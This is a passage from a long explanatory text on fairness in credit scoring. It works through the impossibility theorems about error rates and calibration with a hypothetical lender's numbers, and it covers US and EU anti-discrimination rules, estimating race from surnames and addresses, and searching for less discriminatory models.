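In the example, PPV and TPR are 0.9 in both groups. The formula gives 4 × 1/9 × 0.9, or 40 percent, for A and 1.5 × 1/9 × 0.9, or 15 percent, for B. The whole difference comes from the odds of repayment, p / (1 − p), which the lender does not control.

Suppose a regulator ordered this lender to equalise the false positive rates and keep the predictive value at 90 percent in both groups. To raise B's false positive rate to match A's 40 percent, the lender would need a true positive rate of 240 percent in B, which is impossible. To lower A's to match B's 15 percent, it would need a true positive rate of about 34 percent in A. It would then approve 300 members of A instead of 800 and refuse 530 who would have repaid.

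The lender could instead let the predictive values differ and give B the same error rates as A. With its existing risk grades, it would have to refuse about 6 percent of the applicants in B's two safer grades by lottery, and approve about a quarter of those with a 90 percent risk of default. It would make 700 loans to B with 160 defaults, compared with 600 loans and 60 defaults now. Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nati Srebro proposed a method of this kind in 2016, although it looks absurd as a credit policy. The method uses a separate randomised cut-off for each group to make the lender's decisions about one group as inaccurate as its decisions about the other.

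### The theorem about scores

Chouldechova's identity describes yes-or-no decisions. At about the same time, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Let the score be an applicant's estimated chance of repaying. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group with a score of 0.9, 90 percent repay, and so on for every score.
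- Balance for the positive class: people who would repay have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people who would default have the same average score in both groups.

Under the theorem, a score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the available data allow perfect prediction.

The proof starts from calibration. If 100 people have a score of 0.9, their scores add up to 90, and 90 of them repay. The same holds in every grade, so the scores in a group add up to the number of people in it who would repay, which is 800 in A and 600 in B. Now let x be the average score of people who would default and y the average score of people who would repay. The balance conditions make x and y the same in both groups, so

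200x + 800y = 800

400x + 600y = 600

The equation for A gives x = 4(1 − y), and the equation for B gives x = 1.5(1 − y). Both can hold only if y is 1 and x is 0, so every repayer must have a score of 1 and every defaulter a score of 0. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same and have many solutions. One is to give everyone the same score, which is useless for lending but meets all three conditions.

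The example's scores are calibrated, so they must fail another measure of fairness. Repayers have similar average scores, 0.86 in A and 0.84 in B, but defaulters average 0.57 in A and only 0.25 in B.

The theorem covers any method of scoring, including a loan officer's judgement. It also covers models that use group membership, because the proof allows the inputs to reveal each person's group.

Equal approval rates also conflict with equal error rates when base rates differ. A group's approval rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is its base rate. If both error rates are the same in the two groups, the gap in approval rates is the gap in base rates multiplied by TPR − FPR. That product is zero only when the lender approves defaulters as often as repayers, which makes its decisions no better than a lottery. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) generalizes this result to three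 properties of a score: the same distribution in both groups, the same distribution among people with the same outcome, and the same meaning in both groups. When base rates differ, a useful but imperfect score can have at most one of them.

A lender has slightly more freedom at a single cut-off than these results about whole scores suggest. It could approve 600 people from each group, with a predictive value of 90 percent in both, by refusing 200 of A's safest applicants, about 180 of whom would have repaid.

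### How much a small tolerance helps

No regulator expects two rates to match exactly, so it matters whether the conflict remains when they only need to be nearly equal. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that it does in the limit. As the permitted differences shrink towards zero, the data must approach equal base rates or perfect prediction. But a lender can't work out from this limit what a tolerance of five percentage points would allow.

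*The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) counts the mathematically possible combinations of error rates and predictive values. There were 3,640 combinations when these measures had to be exactly equal between groups, and 199,314 when they could differ by up to 10 points. With a five-point tolerance, many combinations were possible as long as the groups' base rates differed by less than 20 points.

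The example is at that boundary. The lender could keep B as it is, with a PPV of 90 percent, a TPR of 90 percent and an FPR of 15 percent, and aim for 95, 85 and 18 percent in A. Every difference would then be five points or less. The lender now approves 720 of A's repayers and 80 of its defaulters, and it would have to approve 680 and 36 instead. That means removing 44 defaulters but only 40 repayers from A's approvals. The lender's score puts all 800 of those people in the same grade, and it has no way to tell them apart.

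An arithmetically possible combination may therefore be one that no model can reach. The same doubt applies to the experiments in *The Possibility of Fairness*. The paper used the recorded outcomes in five real datasets to search for a set of people whose selection would keep all three measures within tolerance without lowering the predictive value, which was capped at 70 percent. The search succeeded at every list length for 30,000 Taiwanese borrowers, among whom 21 percent of women and 24 percent of men had defaulted. It failed at every length for a Ukrainian school examination in German, where the outcome occurred among 27 percent of rural students and 9 percent of urban ones. The failures are informative because if no suitable list can be found when the outcomes are known, a model that has to predict them won't find one either. The successes show less, since a lender has to choose borrowers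 before anyone has repaid.

Bell and colleagues also proved that splitting people by two characteristics at once, such as race and sex, never narrows the largest difference in base rates and usually widens it. A lender that tests more groups will find fewer models within its tolerance.

Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder (2022) look for a compromise in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*. They adjust a finished model's decisions to make approval rates, error rates and predictive values as similar as possible across groups, and report little loss of performance. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) concludes from evidence of this kind that the impossibility theorems often overstate the practical trade-offs. That seems right when base rates are close, but much less so when they are as far apart as in the example.

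Smola and Smola derived a floor that shows how the trade-off grows for yes-or-no decisions. The sum of the gap in approval rates and the larger of the gaps in TPR and FPR cannot be less than the gap in base rates multiplied by either group's TPR − FPR, which is the model's power to separate repayers from defaulters. In the example, that power is 0.75 in B, so the floor is 0.2 × 0.75, or 15 points. The actual sum is 45 points, 20 from approvals and 25 from false positives. Better data on A might remove up to 30 of those points without making the model worse for B. The lottery policy described above has a sum of 10 points, but it achieves this by reducing the model's power in B to 0.5.

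Their paper's title refers to a different result. Whenever the two groups' data differ at all, a model can pass every test on a finite list and still fail some further test, even if base rates are equal. This is a useful warning to lenders that passing a set of tests doesn't prove a model fair. The result has little legal force, though, because the further test can be based on any difference in the groups' data, including differences that no law addresses.

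In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, Penn and Patty (2026) question the assumption behind all of this work that base rates stay fixed. People may behave differently if the consequences of a decision change. In their model, an institution first equalises the error rates by randomising, then adjusts the rewards or penalties for each group until both groups behave alike. Base rates become equal and the conflict disappears, but the same decision may then have different consequences for members of different groups. A lender that charged one ethnic group higher late fees to improve its repayment rate would break an intent-based standard. The higher fees might not improve repayment anyway, since a borrower who has lost her job can't respond to an incentive.

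### Error rates depend on who applies

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel, 2018) makes the more basic objection that unequal error rates are poor evidence of discrimination, so failing to equalise them matters little.

Suppose the lender runs an advertising campaign that brings in 100 more applicants from B, all with a 90 percent risk of default. The lender refuses them all and treats everybody else as before. B's false positive rate falls from 15 to 12 percent, its true positive rate from 90 to 89 percent, and its approval rate from 60 to 55 percent. The lower approval rate reduces the adverse impact ratio from 0.75 to 0.68, so advertising to more people has made the lender more discriminatory by that measure.

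Economists call this problem inframarginality. Discrimination, as most people understand it, happens at the margin, when a lender applies a stricter cut-off to one group than to another. Error rates are averages that include people far from the cut-off, so they depend on how risk is distributed within each group even when the cut-off is the same for all. The default-rate argument against the Boston mortgage study had the same flaw.

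Corbett-Davies and Goel tested the common explanation that error rates are unequal because the model has worse information about one group. In the Florida data, 21 percent of Black defendants and 12 percent of white defendants were rearrested for violent offences. They built a model of that risk and found that it ranked people about equally well in both groups. It placed a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender 76 percent of the time among Black defendants and 75 percent among white defendants. But at the same cut-off, Black defendants had a much higher false positive rate. When they blurred the scores of Black defendants, the false positive rates became equal only once the 76 percent figure had fallen to 57 percent, barely better than chance.

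They also consider calibration a weak safeguard. If the lender gives every member of B a predicted default risk of 40 percent, the group's true average, the scores are perfectly calibrated for B. Yet the lender then refuses all 1,000 applicants, including the 600 who would repay. A bank can do much the same without recording anyone's race, by scoring people on postcode alone and ignoring their incomes and credit histories.

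They recommend estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and applying one cut-off to everyone. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) supports part of this with a proof that, within a margin, more accurate classifiers depart less from the single-cut-off ideal.

### When the records are wrong

A single cut-off is only as fair as the risk estimates, which come from recorded outcomes that may reflect earlier discrimination. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge this problem, which they call label bias. Police arrest Black people at higher rates than white people for the same minor offences, so a model that predicts arrests will overstate the risk that Black defendants will offend.

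Missed payments are a more reliable record than arrests because lenders' accounts show them regardless of who the borrower is. But expensive loans are harder to repay, so some defaults on loans like Countrywide's subprime ones may be due more to the price than to the borrower.

Suppose that 50 of the 400 expected defaults in group B reflect higher prices in the past, and that these people would repay on equal terms. The true base rate is then 65 percent instead of the recorded 60, so a model that matches the records perfectly overstates B's average risk by five points. The error rates would not reveal this, because the true positive rate also counts those 50 people as defaulters. The approval rate is the only measure in the table that doesn't use repayment records. That is a good reason to start with it, though the approval rate can't show whether a gap is justified.

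This reply weakens the case for trusting a single cut-off, but it doesn't restore the case for equal error rates. If the records are biased, the remedy is better outcome data, such as the repayment histories of people who got loans on the same terms.

### Do the theorems prove that the laws conflict?

The laws mostly do not require the measures of fairness that conflict with one another, so the fact that no model can satisfy every measure does not imply that no model can satisfy every law. None of the laws compared earlier requires equal error rates, equal predictive values or calibration within groups. Regulation B comes closest, because it requires a scoring system that uses age to be statistically sound, but that requirement concerns the system's validity for applicants in general.

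Intent-based and explanation-based standards set no target for group rates. An effects-based standard uses these rates, but only to start an inquiry into whether a disparity is justified and avoidable. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that the disparity in *Griggs* would have been lawful if a high-school diploma had really been necessary for the jobs at Duke Power.

But they go too far in claiming that a single cut-off on accurate risk estimates is enough to rule out an unjustified disparate impact. Two almost equally accurate models that each apply one cut-off to everyone can produce different approval gaps. A lender that used the one with the larger gap could still violate an effects-based standard. The most accurate estimates may also need an aware model, which Regulation B mostly rules out.

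Even if two states did require incompatible measures, a lender might still be able to comply with both, because the theorems apply to one set of decisions about one set of people. The lender could use the same score in both states with different cut-offs, and equalise predictive values in one and error rates in the other. The laws would strictly conflict only if they governed the same applicants.

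The theorems still affect legal arguments, but more modestly. Because some gap is unavoidable whenever base rates differ, a plaintiff who tries enough measures will always find one that shows a gap, and a defendant who wants to show equality will also find a measure that does so. A court should therefore ask why a particular measure matters for the decision at issue. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) matches measures to decisions in this way, suggesting equal false positive rates for detention, where a false positive is a person held who would not have offended, and calibration for a medical score that a doctor reads against one threshold.

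In lending, applicants who would have repaid but were refused have the strongest complaint. If B's true positive rate were 70 percent and A's were 90, that would suggest that the model was missing creditworthy members of B and that a better one might exist. A gap in false positive rates is much weaker evidence of injury, because it concerns people who would have defaulted. However, a real lender can't observe the true positive rate directly.

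Some of the measures also conflict with intent-based law. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) showed that for several definitions of fairness, the best algorithm that satisfies the definition applies different cut-offs to people of different races. A US lender that did this openly would be treating applicants differently because of race. Intent-based law may therefore forbid the most direct way of equalising a measure, but it doesn't require the measure to be equal, so the lender can comply by leaving it unequal.

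### The four-fifths rule

This would change if a law made one of these measures a fixed requirement. The best-known candidate is the four-fifths rule, from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the rule, a group's selection rate counts as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80 percent of the most successful group's rate. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes the rule as having become a general convention in fairness research.

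The example fails the four-fifths threshold, with a ratio of 0.75. To reach 0.80, the lender could approve 40 more members of B from the 50 percent grade, of whom 20 would default, or refuse 50 more members of A from the safest grade, of whom 45 would have repaid. A lender with perfect foresight would also fail, because its ratio would be 0.75 too. If four-fifths were a hard requirement, even this lender would have to make loans it knew would default or refuse people it knew would repay.

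But the guidelines present the rule only as a rough guide to which employers the agencies should look at. Under them, smaller differences can count as adverse impact and larger ones may not, for instance when the numbers are small or special recruiting has made the applicant pool unusual. The recruiting exception would help the lender with the advertising campaign. The guidelines also cover only employment, though lenders have borrowed the arithmetic.

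Passing a measure of unequal effects does not protect an employer either. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a state agency used a written test that 54 percent of Black candidates and 80 percent of white candidates passed. It then promoted 23 percent of all Black candidates and 14 percent of all white candidates. The Supreme Court held that the higher promotion rate for Black candidates did not defeat the claims of those the test had excluded.

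A ratio can be nearly binding in practice without being law. The law firm Reed Smith notes that employers have built compliance systems around four-fifths calculations because falling below that ratio invites an investigation. New York City has gone further since 2023 by requiring employers that use automated hiring tools to publish audits with similar ratios, though it sets no minimum.

The rule's federal backing is now weak. On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) advised the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the employment statute, that the EEOC's interpretations, including the Uniform Guidelines, rest on an unconstitutional reading of that statute. In its announcement, the department argued that the EEOC's guidelines had pressured employers into racial discrimination. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC then planned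 to rescind its interpretive parts of the guidelines, with a projected final action in November 2026 and effective date in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review.

Rescission would change less than it might appear to. The EEOC acknowledges that this statute lets it make binding rules only about procedure, record-keeping and reporting, so its view of adverse impact never bound a court. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) adds that the opinion neither amends the statute nor ends private and state-law claims. A plaintiff could therefore still use the ratio to win a case against an employer that had stopped calculating it.

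### Why European law has no fixed ratio

European courts have not adopted even a rule of thumb for how large a disadvantage must be. In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell reviewed the case law of the Court of Justice and found no consistent threshold. The Court has used phrases such as "considerably smaller percentage" without giving a number, and it decides case by case which groups to compare.

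*Seymour-Smith* (1999) concerned a UK rule that employees needed two years' service before they could claim unfair dismissal. In 1985, about 77 percent of men and 69 percent of women met that requirement, a ratio of 0.89, which would comfortably pass the four-fifths rule. The Court of Justice thought that the figures did not appear to show a considerable difference, but added that a smaller gap could indicate indirect discrimination if it persisted for a long time. A majority of the House of Lords later found that the gap had lasted long enough to do so, but held that the government had justified the service requirement.

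Wachter and colleagues argue that this flexibility is deliberate and worth keeping because it lets judges consider the setting and changes in society. In their view, an engineer who hard-codes a threshold has made a decision that belongs to a court. But the flexibility could also leave a lender unable to tell in advance whether its model is lawful. To address this, they propose a standard form of evidence, conditional demographic disparity, and leave its interpretation to judges.

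The analyst first checks whether a group makes up a larger share of the people refused than of the people approved. Group B makes up 67 percent of the refused (400 of 600) and 43 percent of the approved (600 of 1,400), so the disparity is large. The analyst then repeats the comparison within each set of people who are alike in some relevant respect, such as income, and averages the results.

The measured disparity can depend on which characteristics count as relevant. If the lender compares only people in the same risk grade, the disparity vanishes, because within each grade the model approves everyone or no one. Comparing people with similar incomes may leave some of the disparity, and comparing all applicants leaves all of it. A lender that reported only the comparison by risk grade would be assuming that its own score was a legitimate reason for treating people differently, which is what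 it has to prove. It should give a European court all three sets of figures, with its reasons for thinking each comparison is fair.

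## Measuring effects without data on race or sex

The comparisons of approval rates so far have assumed that the lender knows which group each applicant belongs to. In the United States, a lender making unsecured personal loans usually doesn't know this. With a few exceptions, Regulation B forbids creditors from asking about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. They may ask for age, so they can test directly for effects on older applicants.

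The ban on asking applicants their race or sex keeps the answer from a loan officer who might misuse it, but it also removes the evidence that an effects-based claim needs. In 1999, the Federal Reserve Board proposed lifting the ban for loans other than mortgages. After objections, the Board's staff recommended keeping it and adding an exception for lenders that test themselves (Smith, Hurt and colleagues, 2003, *Amendments to Regulation B (Equal Credit Opportunity)*). The Board agreed.

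### When a lender may ask

Mortgage lenders must ask applicants about race and sex for their HMDA reports, and according to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.5*, some other lenders must ask the owners of businesses seeking certain small-business loans. Neither requirement covers the hypothetical lender's personal loans. However, Regulation B also lets a creditor collect information that a state law, or an agreement with a state attorney general, requires for monitoring compliance. New Jersey could therefore remove much of the difficulty by requiring lenders to record race.

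Otherwise the lender has to rely on the exception for self-tests. The CFPB's *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction* limits these to tests that are designed and used specifically to check compliance with ECOA and that produce information the lender could not get from its loan files. A survey of applicants can qualify, but a statistical analysis of existing loan files cannot. The results of a self-test are privileged, meaning that agencies and applicants cannot obtain them for an ECOA case, as long as the lender corrects any violation that the test shows more likely than not occurred. The lender loses this privilege if it volunteers the results or uses them in its defence.

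The exception seems less useful now that Regulation B no longer recognises an effects test, because a survey designed to measure unequal effects under New Jersey law arguably checks compliance with that law, not with Regulation B. If so, the survey would not be privileged, and the lender might not be allowed to ask the questions, because permission depends on the same definition of a self-test. A survey designed to detect intentional discrimination would still qualify as a self-test.

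The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the processing of "special categories" of data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex, age and nationality are not on that list, so a European lender can often use its ordinary records to test for differences in outcomes by these traits.

The EU's AI Act also provides a legal basis for processing the restricted data. Article 10(5) of the original 2024 version let developers of high-risk systems, which include credit scoring, use such data to detect and correct bias if other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, were not enough. They had to limit access to the data and delete it afterwards. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this permission to developers and users of all AI systems, according to a document from the Council of the EU. The EU's data protection authorities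 replied that the processing should still be allowed only when strictly necessary and within a clearly limited scope, the National Law Review reported.

The final amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act's clause on data protection law now refers to a new Article 4a. IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* describes the result as an extended legal basis for processing that is "strictly necessary" for detecting and mitigating bias. The permission is wider than in 2024, but a lender still has to show why it cannot do without the data. It also has to obtain the data, which applicants have no duty to supply.

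### Estimating race from a surname and an address

US lenders that cannot ask applicants about their race or ethnicity usually estimate it. The standard method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), uses census figures on the racial and ethnic makeup of people with each surname and on where each group lives. The CFPB described its own use of the method in 2014. Black and colleagues found that this gave many companies that were wary of collecting real data a tacitly accepted way to test for disparities.

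Suppose 30 percent of people with an applicant's surname belong to group B and 70 percent to group A. The applicant lives in an area that is home to 0.2 percent of all members of B and 0.05 percent of all members of A. Among a million people with this surname, 300,000 belong to B, and 0.2 percent of them, or 600, should live in the area. The other 700,000 belong to A, and 0.05 percent of them, or 350, should live there. Members of B therefore make up 600 of the 950 people with this surname in the area, so the applicant has about a 63 percent chance of belonging to B.

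With s for the surname and g for the area, the formula is

P(B | s, g) = P(B | s) × P(g | B) / [P(B | s) × P(g | B) + P(A | s) × P(g | A)]

The address more than doubles the probability, because members of B are four times as likely as members of A to live in this area.

The calculation assumes that, within each group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live. If members of A with this surname were clustered in the area, so that 0.2 percent of them lived there too, the correct answer would be 30 percent again. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) adds that the census often undercounts minority groups and that its surname files omit many of their rarer names. Loan applicants may also differ from the residents the census counted.

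The method is harder to use in Europe, where many countries publish no official figures on ethnicity. The law also differs. While Regulation B restricts asking applicants about their race, which a lender doesn't do when it estimates race, the GDPR restricts processing sensitive data, and the Court of Justice held in 2022 that this can include information inferred from other data. A European lender therefore probably needs the same legal basis to estimate ethnicity as to record it.

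### From probabilities to a gap in approval rates

A lender can use these probabilities to estimate each group's approval rate in several ways. It can assign each applicant to their most likely group. It can instead assign only applicants whose probability for a group passes a threshold, and leave out the rest. It can weight applicants by their probabilities, so that the applicant above counts as 0.63 of a member of B and 0.37 of a member of A. Or it can use regression to find the group approval rates that best explain how approvals vary with the probabilities.

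The choice can matter a lot. In the earlier example of a divided city, group B makes up 20 percent of the 1,000 applicants in the north and 80 percent of the 1,000 in the south. Suppose area is the only clue to group membership, and the lender approves 76 percent of applicants in the north and 64 percent in the south.

| Method | Approval rate, A | Approval rate, B | Adverse impact ratio | When it is correct |
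|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest group | 76% | 64% | 0.84 | Its errors happen to cancel |
| Weighting | 73.6% | 66.4% | 0.90 | Neighbours have the same approval rate whatever their group |
| Regression | 80% | 60% | 0.75 | Members of a group have the same approval rate wherever they live |

The regression figures come from solving 0.8a + 0.2b = 76 for the north and 0.2a + 0.8b = 64 for the south, where a and b are the two groups' approval rates. The solution is a = 80 and b = 60.

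The lender can't tell from its data which condition holds. The true gap could be 7 points or 20, and the ratio could be just above or far below 0.90, the threshold some commentators suggest. The same problem affects comparisons between models. If one model met the weighting condition and another met the regression condition, all three methods would give both models the same score, even though one model's gap was almost three times the other's.

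In *Fairness Under Unawareness*, Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) derived the direction of these errors and tested their predictions on about 17 million mortgage applications with known race. The public records omit names, so they estimated race from the census tract alone. Assigning applicants to a race when its estimated probability passed a threshold overstated the approval gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, because the method mainly counted minority applicants in mostly minority areas, who had lower approval rates than those elsewhere. Raising the threshold from 50 to 90 percent increased the overstatement and raised the share of applicants left out from 6.5 to 63 percent.

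Weighting understated the gaps because it gives neighbours the same probabilities, so it misses differences between groups within a neighbourhood. In a study by Greenwald and colleagues of small-business loans arranged through the online marketplace Lendio, weighting with BISG gave an approval gap of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 2.3 when the researchers estimated race from images.

*Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer, 2025) cites that study and recommends regression. It also replaces BISG with probabilities based on surnames alone and adjusts the starting probabilities for income. In a partly simulated test on 2023 mortgage applications in Los Angeles, these changes cut the typical error in the adverse impact ratio between Black and white applicants from 10.6 percentage points to 2.2. An error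 of 10.6 points could make a ratio of 0.80 look like 0.91. The researchers work for Stratyfy, which has a commercial interest in fair-lending software, but their reason for leaving out the address is sound.

Regression is accurate only if the clues affect approval solely through group membership. An address often breaks this condition, because people in poorer areas may have lower approval rates whatever their race. Fisher and colleagues cite a simulation in which regression on BISG probabilities measured a fee correctly when the lender based it on race, but wrongly when the lender based it on neighbourhood income, the kind of neutral rule that an effects-based standard is meant to catch. Surnames are less likely to cause this problem, though estimates that use only surnames vary more from sample to sample.

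*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, 2023) uses addresses to compare people with different surnames who live in similar places. On North Carolina's voter file, this method reduced the error in estimated racial differences in party registration by up to 84 percent. The improvement could be smaller for a lender, because the method was tested on party registration rather than credit.

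Weighting would also work if the lender estimated group membership from every input its model used, as well as from names and addresses. Applicants with identical inputs get identical decisions, so no hidden difference would remain. But this requires a dataset that links race to all those inputs, which the lender lacks.

A more practical check is to compare the results of two methods. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* found similar results in its audit of the online platform whether it weighted people by their probability of belonging to each group or assigned them to their likeliest group. This agreement is reassuring because the two methods often err in opposite directions, but in the divided city both would understate a true gap of 20 points.

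### The dispute over Ally

These errors became a political issue after the 2013 Ally settlement, in which federal agencies had used BISG. The American Financial Services Association commissioned a study that tested the method on mortgage borrowers whose race was known. With an 80 percent threshold, BISG correctly identified fewer than a quarter of the Black borrowers. In 2015, Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee published internal CFPB documents and argued that the Bureau had known its method was error-prone.

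The low identification rate is weaker evidence against the method than it seems, because an estimate for a whole group can be accurate without identifying anyone, just as a pollster can estimate turnout without knowing who will vote. The stronger criticism was that the method overstated disparities, as several studies had found. Chen and colleagues explained how that happens when analysts use a threshold. But the CFPB did not explain in its 2014 report how it turned probabilities into disparities, and one later researcher assumed that it had put the probabilities directly into a regression. If so, the threshold explanation does not apply. The estimate could still have been too high if dealers in mostly minority areas charged everyone larger markups, as the example of the divided city suggests.

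Without records of race, nobody could measure the error in Ally's own case, and because Ally settled, no court ruled on the method. Paying compensation was harder because it requires identifying individuals. If an administrator paid 100 people who each had a 63 percent chance of belonging to B, about 37 would be outside the group.

### Surveys, outside bodies and encryption

A lender can use a voluntary survey to ask applicants their race or sex instead of guessing, but those who answer may not represent all applicants. Suppose the true approval rates are 80 percent in group A and 60 percent in group B, and that a fifth of the refused applicants in B respond, compared with half of everyone else. Among 1,000 applicants from each group, the lender gets responses from 400 approved and 100 refused members of A, and from 300 approved and 80 refused members of B. The approval rates among respondents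 are 80 and 79 percent, so the gap almost disappears. Asking before the decision would help, though some applicants will suspect that their answer will affect it.

A smaller survey may be most useful as a check on the estimates. If the lender learned the race of a random sample of applicants, it could see whether neighbours from different groups had the same approval rate and choose its method accordingly. With 1,000 answers from each group, the standard error of the gap in approval rates would be about two percentage points.

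An outside body could instead hold the group data, match it to the lender's decisions and return only totals. This works best where the body already has the data. In 2024 the Dutch statistics office supplied figures on migration background for a review of how the student-finance agency selected people for fraud checks. Elsewhere someone has to collect the data, pay for the matching and protect a file that links race to loan decisions. A US contractor that asked applicants for the data on the lender's behalf would probably come under the same ban as the lender. In Europe, the AI Act's original permission to use such data applied only if no other party could access it, which would rule out sending it to an outside auditor.

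Encrypted computation can count approvals by group without creating a file of each applicant's race or sex. Suppose applicants code their group as 1 for B and 0 for A. Each applicant's phone picks a very large random number, sends it to an auditor, and sends the lender the code minus that number. Neither number alone reveals the applicant's group. The lender and the auditor each add up their numbers for the approved applicants, and the sum of the two totals is the number of approved applicants from B.

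The lender and the auditor must not collude, and neither can open individual files to investigate an odd result. Small groups are also a risk, since the total for a group of one reveals that person's answer. In 2018, Chen and colleagues considered secure protocols for this kind of test to be lacking. Even with good software, encryption probably does not avoid Regulation B's ban, because the lender is still asking applicants about race.

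### Whether lenders may keep testing

Estimation is therefore likely to remain the main method for US personal loans, if lenders may still use it. The CFPB declined to confirm in the 2026 rule that they may, even for lenders checking their compliance with ECOA itself. Its reasoning elsewhere in the rule is not encouraging. It said that the threat of disparate-impact liability compels creditors to do fair-lending analyses, and it worried that creditors might then change outcomes by treating people differently because of race.

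But the rule does not prohibit the analysis. According to the CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*, that section governs what information a creditor may gather, and another section governs how the creditor may use it. An estimate does not appear to be the kind of deliberate proxy that Regulation B forbids if the lender uses it only for testing and keeps it away from the people and software making decisions. It would become one if the lender put it into its model.

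The remaining risk is that the results could be used as evidence against the lender. One lawyer told Black and colleagues that testing without a legal mandate could add to a firm's legal risk. BISG estimates come from existing loan files, so they are not protected by the self-test privilege, which does not apply anyway in a case brought only under state law. Lawyers who direct the work may be able to claim attorney-client privilege. But a lender that wants to use its estimates in New Jersey to show that no less discriminatory model was available will have to disclose them.

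## Searching for a less discriminatory model

Under an effects-based standard, a lender that finds an approval gap may have to switch to another model if one would serve the business with a smaller gap. In some cases the lender must itself prove that no such model exists. This can be hard even if its engineers trained the current model to predict default as well as possible, because there are often many models that predict about equally well, and some have much smaller gaps than others.

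### Why a search can succeed

Two models can be equally accurate but make many of their mistakes about different people, which researchers call model multiplicity. The lender's current model, which approves 800 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 600 of 1,000 from group B, gets 280 of its 2,000 decisions wrong. It refuses 140 people who would have repaid and approves 140 who will default. Another model could also make 280 mistakes, many of them about different people, and a training method that only counts mistakes would rate the two the same. Which model the lender ends up with depends partly on chance, such as which records were in the training sample, and partly on choices that could reasonably have gone the other way, such as whether to include a particular input.

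In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) trained thousands of models on public data about incomes, employment and mortgage applications. They used three common training methods and repeated each one many times with different random elements. The gap in favourable predictions between white people and everyone else often varied by about 20 percentage points between the best and worst models, while accuracy nearly always varied by less than five. However, they trained each model on fewer than 3,000 records, and they expect less variation at lenders that have hundreds of thousands.

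If a lender can sometimes shrink its gap with little or no loss of accuracy, it can't just assert that accuracy requires the gap. Black et al. (2024) argued in a law article that firms should therefore have a duty to search for a less discriminatory model, since they control the training.

Suppose the hypothetical lender's engineers retrain their model with a slightly different set of inputs. The new model is still blind and still uses one cut-off for everyone, but it approves 780 members of A, of whom 75 default, and 640 members of B, of whom 80 default.

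| | Current model | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in A | 800 | 780 |
| Approved in B | 600 | 640 |
| Adverse impact ratio | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Approved and repay | 1,260 | 1,265 |
| Approved and default | 140 | 155 |
| Default rate among the approved | 10.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct decisions | 86.0% | 85.5% |

The alternative narrows the approval gap from 20 points to 14. It also makes 20 more loans, 15 of which end in default.

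### Four ways to search

The simplest method is to drop one input, retrain the model, and measure the change in its accuracy and approval gap. The engineers then restore that input and drop the next. Most of the people Black and colleagues asked said this was their firm's main method, and a former regulator said companies generally went no further. Engineers can also replace an input with a fairer version. For example, gross income understates what many older applicants can afford, because less of their income is taxable, so a lender could adjust it for tax.

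Dropping inputs one at a time works well for a scorecard with a dozen inputs. In a model with hundreds, the remaining inputs usually supply most of the missing information, so the decisions hardly change. The method also misses improvements that depend on changing several inputs together, and a model with 300 inputs has 44,850 possible pairs.

A broader method is to train many candidate models, discard those that perform too badly, and choose the one with the smallest gap. The candidates can differ in their inputs, their settings, or only the random elements of training. A few of the interviewed firms built thousands of candidates and chose the fairest of those that performed within one or two percent of the best.

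Critics have objected that such a search could go on forever, since the next model might always be better. Hays and colleagues answer with a rule for stopping. If a lender has trained t models by the same random procedure, the probability that the next one will beat the best so far is at most

p = 1 − [(t − 1)/α + 1]^(−1/(t − 1))

where α is the accepted risk that this limit is wrong. No gap can fall below zero, so the expected improvement from one more model is at most p times the smallest gap found so far. With α at 5 percent and a smallest gap of 14 points, the limit is about 1 point after 100 models and 0.14 points after 1,000. The lender can stop once the limit is too small to justify the cost of another model, and show a court the calculation.

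The actual gains in their experiments shrank much faster than the limit. After about 60 models, each new one reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percentage point on average. Training cost only about $0.00004 per model, though a lender's own models would cost far more.

The calculation covers only models that the chosen procedure could produce, so it can't rule out a better model of another kind. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Samad, Akinwumi et al., 2025) recommends that lenders compare different families of model (a "horizontal search") before or instead of adjusting the settings within one family (a "vertical search"). Four of the paper's five authors work for NFHA.

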